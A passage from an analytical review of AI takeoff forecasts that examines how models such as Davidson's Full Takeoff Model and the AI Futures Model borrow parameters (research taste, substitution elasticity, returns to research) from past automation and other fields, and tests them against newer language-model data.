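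### The human range in the AI Futures Model

A later model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the spread of human ability differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model, and the group updated its forecasts in 2026. The model separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from them. Once AI has automated all coding, the pace of progress depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves.

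Human researchers supply the unit of measurement. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. This means that such a person gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Between and beyond these points it assumes a constant rate:

taste = 3.7^(s/3.1)

where s is the number of standard deviations above the median. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste then rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each OOM of effective compute.

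The group had no direct measurements of that last number, the taste slope, so it estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other metrics. This is the same kind of evidence as the game histories, and it requires the bridging assumption that research taste resembles those other abilities. The choice of comparison could matter a great deal, since AI took 3 years to cross the human range in image classification and around 50 in chess. These metrics are still a better basis than brain size, because the measurements come from AI and researchers can check the slope as AI improves.

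The model also extends the scale above any human. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. If the best is at the 99.9th percentile, the AI is about 9 standard deviations above the median, where the formula gives a taste of 3.7³, or about 50. The model includes limits that reduce such values. A survey by the group suggested that taste rises at a steady rate within the human range, but it had only 12 respondents. Nobody has data on whether taste would keep rising at that rate up to 9 standard deviations.

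Taste alone speeds up progress only if it doubles enough times per doubling of effective compute to outweigh the growing difficulty of each further doubling of software efficiency. With median parameters, progress from taste alone slows down, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. In the group's earlier model, published with its scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Most of the difference between the two models comes from the taste slope, so in many runs a rapid acceleration depends on an estimate drawn from AI's record on other tasks.

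### Measured progress in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since begun to measure research taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, a benchmark in which language models predict which papers will gain citations fastest, and concludes that the models' taste is not superhuman. But citations also depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper, so a model might score well just by following trends, or badly despite excellent judgement.

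*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports Favaro and Clark's comparison of actual decisions made in AI research by Anthropic's Claude models and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. A 64% win rate is a lead of about 100 Elo points, which is small compared with the 2,800 points between an intermediate amateur and the world's best player in Go. It isn't clear how much human researchers would differ from each other on the same test, so we can't tell how much of the human range Claude has crossed.

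*TasteVal* (2026) comes closest to measuring the quantity that the AI Futures Model needs. It compares AI systems with human experts at experimental research and expresses better taste as a multiplier on experimental compute. Since a break in the trend, that multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. A 10-point gain would therefore be equivalent to having about 4.5 times as much experimental compute. *TasteVal* applies this rate to the AI Futures Model, assuming that it holds for the whole forecast period, and also makes an assumption about the parts of research taste that its test doesn't cover. The rate should carry more weight than a slope borrowed from other tasks because it was measured on the relevant skill, but the trend changed recently and may change again.

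None of these tests measures the gap in Davidson's sense, because research is a small part of the economy. But the lower end of his gap, the point where AI can readily do 20% of cognitive work by value, is becoming easier to check. His best guess is that this takes 10^32 effective FLOP. At the growth rate used earlier for the lifetime anchor, the largest training runs reached about 10^29 in 2026. If studies of real workplaces find that AI can already readily do 20% of cognitive work by value, then either the gap is about 7 OOMs or AGI needs far less than 10^36 FLOP. A gap that wide would make takeoff slower than he forecast, while a lower requirement for AGI would bring it much closer.

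## Checking inputs taken from past automation

The effective FLOP gap affects how soon AI can take over more tasks. The tasks that AI still can't do then limit how much faster output or research grows. A hospital that automates all its paperwork still needs nurses, so it can't treat many more patients. Economists represent this with task-based growth models, in which many tasks together produce output. How strongly the remaining tasks limit growth depends on a substitution parameter, called rho in the Full Takeoff Model. Evidence about its value comes mostly from earlier automation and from other industries.

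### How unautomated tasks limit output

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that the sector with the slowest productivity growth can hold back a whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. If AI speeds up only the writing, growth soon depends on construction, because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings.

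Modellers usually describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (w₁y₁^ρ + w₂y₂^ρ + … + wₙyₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, each y is the output of one task, and the weights w add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how far producers shift from one input to another when relative prices change by 1%. If ρ is 1, more of one task fully makes up for less of another. If ρ is 0, the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, in which a 1% increase in one task's output always raises total output by a fixed percentage. If ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, and the more negative it is, the more the scarcest task limits total output.

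Davidson uses this function to calculate how much a given amount of automation can raise output. Suppose people do all the tasks, dividing their time evenly, and AI then automates a share x of them. The workers move to the remaining tasks and put 1/(1 − x) times as much work into each. If AI matches that output on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. If AI's output on its tasks grows without limit, their terms in the sum shrink towards zero, because ρ is negative, and only the human tasks limit the total. The increase in output therefore lies between two bounds:

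1/(1 − x) and [1/(1 − x)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

The exponent also equals 1/(1 − σ). With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ, σ is 0.67 and the exponent is 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. The upper bound for 75% falls to 8 if ρ is −2 and rises to 4,096 if ρ is −0.2.

Only unlimited AI labour would reach those upper bounds. The table uses the same function to show what happens at 75% automation with less of it. (The middle rows are illustrative calculations and not Davidson's.)

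| AI's output on each automated task, relative to people's on each remaining task | Increase in total output, ρ = −2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 times | 7.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 100 times | 8 | 38 | 80 |
| 1,000 times | 8 | 53 | 250 |
| Unlimited | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

If AI does ten times as much as people on each task, it hardly matters whether ρ is −0.5 or −0.2. The difference becomes large only when AI labour is abundant, as Davidson expects it to be. His best guesses imply enough computing power to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time someone trains the first one, while only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems.

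The parameter also affects when AI starts to matter. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson first uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which has no upper bound. Under this form, once AI performs about 25% of software or hardware research tasks, it adds more to the growth of research inputs than rising human investment does. He guesses that bottlenecks would raise this threshold to about 35%.

### Where the value of rho comes from

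Davidson calls the empirical evidence on these bottlenecks only "weakly-relevant". His full report discusses bottlenecks in section 6. An earlier note in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives one historical pattern that fits the model. Agriculture, which is now largely automated, has fallen as a share of GDP, while education and healthcare, which are harder to automate, have grown. Manufacturing's share has also fallen in rich countries.

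A negative ρ predicts the decline of farming. In the CES function, spending on a task is proportional to its output raised to the power ρ, so when ρ is negative, the tasks whose output grows fastest lose share. If ρ is −0.5 and the output of automated tasks grows a hundredfold relative to other tasks, relative spending on them falls to a tenth of its former level. If ρ were positive, it would rise instead. The decline of farming is therefore fair evidence that ρ is negative across the whole economy.

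Forecasters can infer much less from past automation about how negative ρ is. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer, even if its price doesn't change, and countries can import manufactured goods. A forecaster who attributed the whole decline of agriculture and manufacturing to complementary tasks would make ρ too negative.

Estimates of substitution between capital and labour are another possible source. Economists derive them from how the mix of machines and workers changes when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. But higher wages lead firms both to rely more on tasks that machines already do and to automate additional tasks. The additional automation makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are, so σ between tasks should be lower than the measured figure. Economists who model automation often set σ between tasks at 0.5,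 which makes ρ equal to −1. The upper bound for 75% automation is then 16, a quarter of Davidson's figure.

The bridging assumption is that research tasks hold each other back about as much as sectors or industrial tasks did in the past. This assumes both that the future will resemble the past and that research resembles the wider economy. The second claim looks weaker, because a researcher can often replace a slow experiment with a calculation, while consumers can't replace food with the products of other sectors.

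Davidson also sets a separate limit based on physical capital, because neither people nor AI can do the work of machines and equipment. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would increase GDP about 6-fold and hardware research about 100-fold. A note in the *Takeoff speeds report* puts the GDP figure at about 4. The CES function gives the same figure if ρ is −0.5 and capital's share is 50%, since 0.5^(1/−0.5) is 4. For hardware research, he assumes a capital share of 30%, and the same ρ gives only about 11. Reaching 100 would require a ρ of about −0.26.

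The difference comes from a thought experiment. He thought billions of copies of the smartest people, thinking at 100 times normal speed, could accelerate research enormously but couldn't supply goods and services nearly as fast with existing technology. The 100-fold limit therefore fails the counterfactual test as an analogy with past automation, because it would probably have been the same if farming had kept its share of output. Objections to the limit should address how fast research can go, since that is what he was judging.

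### What past automation lacked

No earlier wave of automation reached every task. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson treats AI as a continuation and acceleration of past automation that leads to full automation for the first time. With ρ at −0.5, the upper bound on output is 1,000 times the starting level at 90% automation and a million times at 99%. At 100%, no cognitive tasks are left to limit output, and only capital does. Data from economies in which people always had plenty of work left can't show whether output would behave like this as the last few per cent of tasks are automated.

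The function keeps σ constant however extreme the mix of inputs becomes, but economists estimate σ from much smaller changes. A software team might do almost as well with half its testers and more computing power, yet fail if it had no testers. In that case σ would be high in the data but low in the extreme conditions being forecast. σ could instead be low in the data and high in those conditions, if people who now depend on a scarce input find ways to avoid it once the incentive is large enough.

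Earlier machines also left new tasks to people. Machines have already automated most of the work that people did before the Industrial Revolution, which was mostly farming, but workers moved into occupations that hardly existed then. AI might learn the new occupations too. Davidson's model has a fixed list of tasks and treats a new task as a new use of an existing one that AI can't yet perform. The growing weight of unautomated tasks can then represent new work, but only until AI can do everything on the list.

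The bounds also assume that displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks. If nobody moved, automating 75% of tasks with ρ at −0.5 would multiply output by 1 to 16 instead of 4 to 64. Moving farm workers into other jobs took generations. Davidson acknowledges leaving out this delay and expects it to matter most if AI automates whole jobs. If AI automates only part of a job, the worker can continue with the rest.

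### The same check on other economic models

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones among its sources. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), assumes that σ is less than 1 and connects this assumption to Baumol's argument and to the declining shares of agriculture and manufacturing. It shows that growth can stay steady while machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so automation is compatible with slow growth. The pattern breaks if the unautomated share starts to shrink at a different rate. The model explains the past well, but we can't infer from the past how quickly AI will shrink that share.

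*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, divides labour into a fixed set of tasks, which AI gradually takes over according to a simple rule. According to its documentation, real tasks might complement and replace each other in more complicated ways, and new tasks could appear during automation. Leaving out new tasks tends to raise the model's growth forecast if AI can't do them at first, while leaving out productivity growth from sources other than AI tends to lower it. A substitution value based on past industries would add the same bridging assumption to the model.

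*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) also treats tasks as complements, but its main results depend on whether there is a maximum complexity for human tasks, where more complex tasks need more computation. If there is a maximum, AI eventually automates everything and wages collapse. Otherwise, some work always remains for people, and wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough. History can't show whether a maximum exists. A forecaster who sets one based on the brain's computing capacity is again using the biological analogy that the Full Takeoff Model inherited from Cotra.

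Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reaches a very low estimate, an increase in total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) of at most 0.66% over ten years. He starts with studies suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks by value and that automation would pay in 23% of those cases, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then estimates an average cost saving of 14.4% on these tasks from experiments with early AI tools:

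0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the substitution parameter, σ, because it hardly matters when the changes are small. Past automation therefore has little influence on the estimate. Its analogies are between branches of AI. The 23% comes from computer vision, and the savings come from a few kinds of work, such as writing and customer support. Acemoglu and Davidson disagree mainly about how much of the economy AI will be able to automate. If AI could do half of all tasks, Acemoglu would need a value for σ too.

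### Substitution between researchers and compute

AI companies use both researchers and computing power to improve algorithms, so one can estimate how easily one can replace the other in AI research itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) does this using data from four companies. Its σ differs from the one between cognitive tasks and corresponds to another part of Davidson's model, in which the computing power available for experiments limits software research much as capital limits the production of goods.

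In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(research compute, labour)^λ

F is a CES function and θ sets the scale. The exponent φ determines whether improvements become easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ accounts for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Whitfill and Wu then imagine an AI that can fully replace human researchers and ask whether progress would explode if the stock of hardware stayed fixed.

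If σ is below 1, scarce compute limits F no matter how many AI researchers there are, so an explosion requires φ > 1. But then even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, that limit disappears and an explosion instead requires φ + λ > 1, which depends on the returns to research.

They estimate σ from the way companies spend money. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises costs should use more compute per researcher. The size of this response is σ:

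ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

An estimate based on 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58. This suggests that AI companies can easily replace compute with labour.

Whitfill and Wu's second version measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, because useful experiments may have to grow as the largest models do. They added training compute to the equation, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

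The same history supports both results. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted spending from staff to compute, as one would expect if compute could replace people. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If experiments are the real input, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

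| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. However, the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, where compute limits progress. Its standard error is about 0.10, so the data don't clearly exclude a value of 1 or slightly more. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also compatible with values on either side of 1. So even for raw compute, the prospect of an explosion can depend on how one calculates the price of compute.

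The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, even though the second version is meant to study that input. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

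The constant ratio also undermines a test they propose. They argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation. Adding it would probably change σ whichever version is right. This overlap also helps explain why the second version fits 98% of the variation. We would learn more from better records from inside the companies, or from experiments that give research teams different amounts of compute, than from another analysis of the same 27 observations.

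### Whether the old elasticities still apply

Economists who expect compute to limit AI progress argue that in most production, more of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of another, and that earlier technologies didn't change this. AI researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and a convincing test may need a large training run. If it does, millions of automated researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

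Davidson's reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this is the best objection to rapid progress through software alone. But he argues that labour and compute probably replace each other more easily in AI research than in the industries economists have studied. Researchers can choose and design their experiments more carefully, or test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. In Whitfill and Wu's model, someone who can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. However, a fixed advantage like this only raises the limit. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

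The history of AI provides another argument against a low σ. By rough estimates, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by 8 orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by 3 or 4. If ρ between them were −0.5, the contribution of an extra 1% of compute, relative to an extra 1% of labour, would have fallen by a factor of 100 to 300. So if compute is an important bottleneck now, additional researchers must have been almost useless in 2012, which is hard to believe. The argument works only if raw compute is the right measure. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, the number that companies can run has grown by far less than 8 orders of magnitude, and the argument may fail.

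Whitfill has written that σ might also change over time, in which case an explosion could begin and then fizzle out. For example, small experiments might be enough to find the first improvements, while later ones appear only at full scale. An estimate based on 2014 to 2024 would then be a poor guide to the period being forecast, even though it uses data from AI companies.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates these bottlenecks more carefully, considering shortages of human labour, of data, and of compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Any of these shortages could weaken the effect of better AI on further progress, so a high σ between researchers and experimental compute would remove only one possible limit.

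*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the limit from human labour and leaves out those from experimental and training compute. In its model, research tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1, but the share that only people can do keeps shrinking. A 1% improvement in technology raises the research that AI does with each unit of compute by η% and reduces the human-only share by μ%. In the CES function, the upper bound on research output then rises by about μ/(1 − σ)%. If σ and μ are both 0.5, each 1% improvement raises the bound by about 1%.

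A low elasticity from past automation therefore doesn't show that human tasks will stop AI research from accelerating. It measures how much those tasks hold back the rest at a given level of automation, but AI may keep reducing their share. A forecaster who uses the old elasticities to predict slow progress also needs evidence that AI will remain unable to do some research tasks, or that experiments will remain scarce. Records of which research work AI has already taken over are better evidence about the human tasks than the history of farming. The present data on experiments are too weak to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, so forecasters should run the model with σ both above and below 1.

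## Checking inputs taken from past returns to research

If AI takes over AI research and a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't hold it back, the speed of software progress depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Economists have measured this for farming, computer chips and whole economies. Forecasters have applied the economists' equation to AI, sometimes using their estimates from those fields.

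### The research model and its threshold

The equation comes from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. Economists call such models semi-endogenous: research within the economy produces progress, but steady progress requires research effort to keep growing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of a technology and I is the research input. As in Whitfill and Wu's equation, θ sets the scale and λ allows for duplicated work. With a larger β, improvements become harder to find more quickly as the technology advances. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. As Davidson puts it, each doubling of cumulative research input doubles efficiency r times. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, and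 many estimates use this shortcut.

Now suppose that AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. Replacing I with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement makes the next come sooner. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion, φ + λ > 1, is equivalent to r > 1 because their φ equals 1 − β.

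The *Takeoff speeds report* explains this with an example in which 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative research input. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is above 1, software efficiency has more than doubled in the meantime, so more than 2,000 AI researchers share the work and finish it in less than a year.

The table shows how much depends on r. It assumes that λ is 1, that r stays constant and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. (These are illustrative calculations from the equation.)

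| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 3 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 0.32 | 4.4 | Over 60,000 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With r at 0.8, they take only about two years, so progress can be very fast for a while even below the threshold. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. Davidson roughly estimates that the first doubling would take 4 million researcher-years, and that developers could run 100 million AGIs to do the work. They would finish in about two weeks, which he rounds up to a month. r cannot stay above 1 forever, because it must fall as software approaches its physical limits.

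### Davidson's value for software

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For efficiency, he used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet image classifiers, which is equivalent to continuous growth of 52% a year. For research input, he used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the researchers publishing papers in three branches of machine learning and weighted them by the average salary of scientists in their countries. After correcting for inflation, Davidson got annual growth of 20% in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items). Dividing 52% by the figure for vision gives 2.6, which he rounds to 2.5.

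He then halved this to 1.25, in line with Cotra's slower rate for AGI. One of her reasons was that researchers working on ImageNet could see quickly whether a change had helped. Davidson adds that people may choose to measure progress in the branches where it is fastest. But he accepts his reviewer's argument that some algorithms help more in larger training runs.

The halving is the most important step in the estimate because it lowers r from 2.5, where moderate errors would not change the conclusion, to 1.25, where they could. If research input in computer vision had grown by 26% a year instead of 20%, the halved value would be exactly 1, which is the threshold. The next table repeats Davidson's division with the growth rates of all three branches.

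| Growth of research input | r from the ImageNet rate | r after halving |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (computer vision) | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 36% (language processing) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 42% (graphs) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Only the first row compares research and results in the same branch. The other two show how easily an error in the research data could move r across the threshold, and are not rival estimates. Davidson suspects that inputs actually grew more slowly than in Besiroglu's figures, partly because many of the new authors are young and the number of authors may not track the number of full-time researchers. He also notes that cumulative input, which the model uses, probably grew more slowly than annual input. Both corrections would raise r. In his simulations he varies r from 0.8 to 5, which covers both outcomes but lies mostly on the side of acceleration.

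In Cotra's model, the slower rate of algorithmic progress only delays the year when developers can afford the training run. Davidson also uses the rate to set the strength of a feedback loop, so in his model the same cautious judgement affects whether software progress accelerates at all.

For hardware, Davidson uses a much higher r of 5.2. He divided the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative spending on semiconductor research, which gave 7.1 for 1970 to 2008, 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, and 5.2 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. He lets r fall towards zero as chips approach their physical limits. Applying the history of chip research to future chip research is a modest bridging assumption, but he had to decide which research to count. He counts semiconductor research, at about $80 billion a year, but could have counted all of computing and electronics, at about $400 billion,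 or only work on AI chips, at perhaps a few billion. Even a large error would leave r for hardware well above 1, although feedback through hardware is slower because manufacturers have to produce the new chips.

### Returns in the economy, chess and other software

The best-known estimates of research returns come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. According to Erdil and colleagues, the central estimate of r for total factor productivity in the United States is about 0.32. Dividing annual productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 (1.41%) by annual growth in research input (5.15%) gives a similar r of about 0.27. If AI software had returns like these, progress from automated research would soon become very slow.

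However, the data only weakly support the claim that this research input raised productivity. The two series rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about three independent observations for separating β from λ. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the researchers counted had no effect on productivity. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six. If one assumes that λ is positive, r is about 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.06, so the estimate is fairly precise only on the assumption that this research caused the growth.

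Applying an estimate of returns to research based on a country's productivity to AI also assumes that research affects the two in similar ways. Economists infer productivity from the output that labour and capital don't account for, so it also reflects how well the economy allocates resources. Software efficiency is closer to what researchers directly improve, so estimates from other software are better comparisons.

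Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has a detailed record of its improvement since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in Elo rating into equivalent reductions in computation, treating about 99 points as a doubling of speed. They found an r of about 0.8. A large part of the improvement came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. An average over a decade can hide such jumps, and forecasters can't use it to predict when the next one will come.

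Choosing the research input is hard for chess too. One could count the people working on the leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster input growth means a lower r. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of input improves the fit significantly, so the data often can't be used to choose between them.

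They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and programs that solve logical and mathematical problems. With so little data in these fields, they used Bayesian estimates, which combine the observations with a probability distribution chosen in advance, so the results depend partly on that choice.

Later models reuse these numbers. *GATE* sets returns to software research (r) at 1.25 and cites Erdil and colleagues' results for fields such as computer vision and chess. Davidson also uses 1.25, but he got it by halving an ImageNet estimate. The match is only weak evidence for the value, because both numbers draw on computer vision and the halving was a judgement. The *GATE* documentation is also inconsistent, using a λ of 0.4 to derive its measure of diminishing returns but a λ of 0.14 to set the scale of the equation. Using 0.14 throughout, with the same diminishing returns, would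 lower r to about 0.44. Anyone relying on the model's software results should check which value the code uses.

### Estimates from language models

Researchers can now estimate r from the systems that forecasters care about. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed to pretrain a language model to a given standard falls by two-thirds each year. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, combines this finding with an estimate that research effort triples each year, since staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown at roughly that rate. Dividing one rate by the other gives an r of about 1, which is the threshold.

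This is close to Davidson's 1.25, but both growth rates behind it are very different from his. A threefold gain each year is a continuous rate of 110%, about twice the ImageNet rate and four times the rate Davidson assumed for AGI. He expected slower progress than on ImageNet, which was wrong for language models. But research effort also grew more than five times as fast as his 20%, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

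They cancel only if one counts research effort at the leading companies. With Besiroglu's figure of 36% a year for the whole field of language processing, the same efficiency gains would imply an r of about 3. The periods don't match exactly, but the difference shows that the choice between a narrow and a broad measure matters even in data from AI itself. The narrow measure seems better for a forecast about a few companies automating their own research, though the broad one may be better if those companies depend heavily on ideas published elsewhere.

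Estimates of efficiency gains also differ. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining efficiency has improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) put the gain from all stages of development at 3.5-fold a year, and Ho (2026) puts it at tenfold. The table below gives the r that each figure implies if research effort triples every year. Its last column applies a test from Cunningham and colleagues, explained below. (Except in the row for Ho and colleagues, the last two columns are calculations from their formula.)

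| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r | Rise in research effort needed per capability point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

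The threshold of 1 applies when AI does all the research and a doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce. Two 2025 papers study what might happen then: *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Eth and Davidson's estimates, like those of Erdil and colleagues, imply that software progress would not accelerate if a constant number of people did the research, so any acceleration has to come from AI's contribution.

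Eth and Davidson also use an explicit formula for how people, AI and experiments combine to produce research. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how AI differs from human researchers and how much greater intelligence helps. They replace it with two quantities that one could measure:

r × (rise in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

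They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's score, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. If r is 1, progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if each additional point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

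But the effect may have increased recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the fourfold gain had all come from the last nine points, the effect would have been about 15% per point. The conclusion also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. With Ho's tenfold gain, the required effect is only 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort would then have to be growing more than about 3.7-fold a year for the feedback to fall below the threshold. That is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues are right to conclude that their central estimates fall short of the threshold, but the data do not rule out feedback above it.

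They also describe a second way to estimate AI's effect, using the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Older studies of the trade-off between training better models and running models for longer suggest that one more capability point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of spending gives the effect on total research effort. For a 15% effect, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers. No public data show the current share, and the studies behind the 15% to 30% estimate are out of date.

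### Which assumptions are still analogies

Forecasters who have data from language models no longer need ImageNet, chess or the American economy to choose r. But the language model data still come mostly from people doing research while their computing power grew rapidly, whereas the forecast is about AI doing research on a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues state openly that they combine people, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single measure of research effort. This assumption lets them use the record of human research as an indication of what AI research will achieve. They explain that it could fail because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of a training system than others, and some parts have limited room for improvement. For example, if low-level code uses half of a chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast. AI might quickly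 find all the gains of this kind and then depend on improvements it is worse at finding. Software progress would then accelerate for a while and slow down again, even if the average historical r was above 1.

Growing compute is another difference between the past and the forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that software and computing power grew together, so estimates of r may credit software with gains that needed larger training runs. The transformer's growing advantage in larger runs is one example. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme case:

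capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, and after that developers need a larger training run to benefit from further improvements. If real progress works even partly this way, an r measured during rapid growth in compute is too high for a forecast in which compute stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues' lower figure for small models is a reason to take values of r well below 1 seriously in such a forecast.

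The argument for the threshold also depends on how much computation each AI researcher needs to run, because this determines how many a fixed stock of chips can support. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out, existing estimates of r for AI research instead measure how much computation it takes to train a model. A method that halves the computation needed for training doesn't double the number of copies that developers can run, unless it also reduces the computation needed to run each copy. Nobody yet knows whether research has similar returns for both kinds of efficiency. AI companies could find out by applying the same calculation to their own records of the computation used to run models.

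## Checking inputs taken from past economic growth

Forecasters use past growth in two ways. Some extrapolate from thousands of years of world output to ask whether growth could speed up again, as Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. Others estimate how fast AI investment could grow by looking at how fast particular industries grew when demand suddenly rose. The Full Takeoff Model uses numbers from these industrial comparisons directly as inputs.

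### Growth modes and accelerating growth

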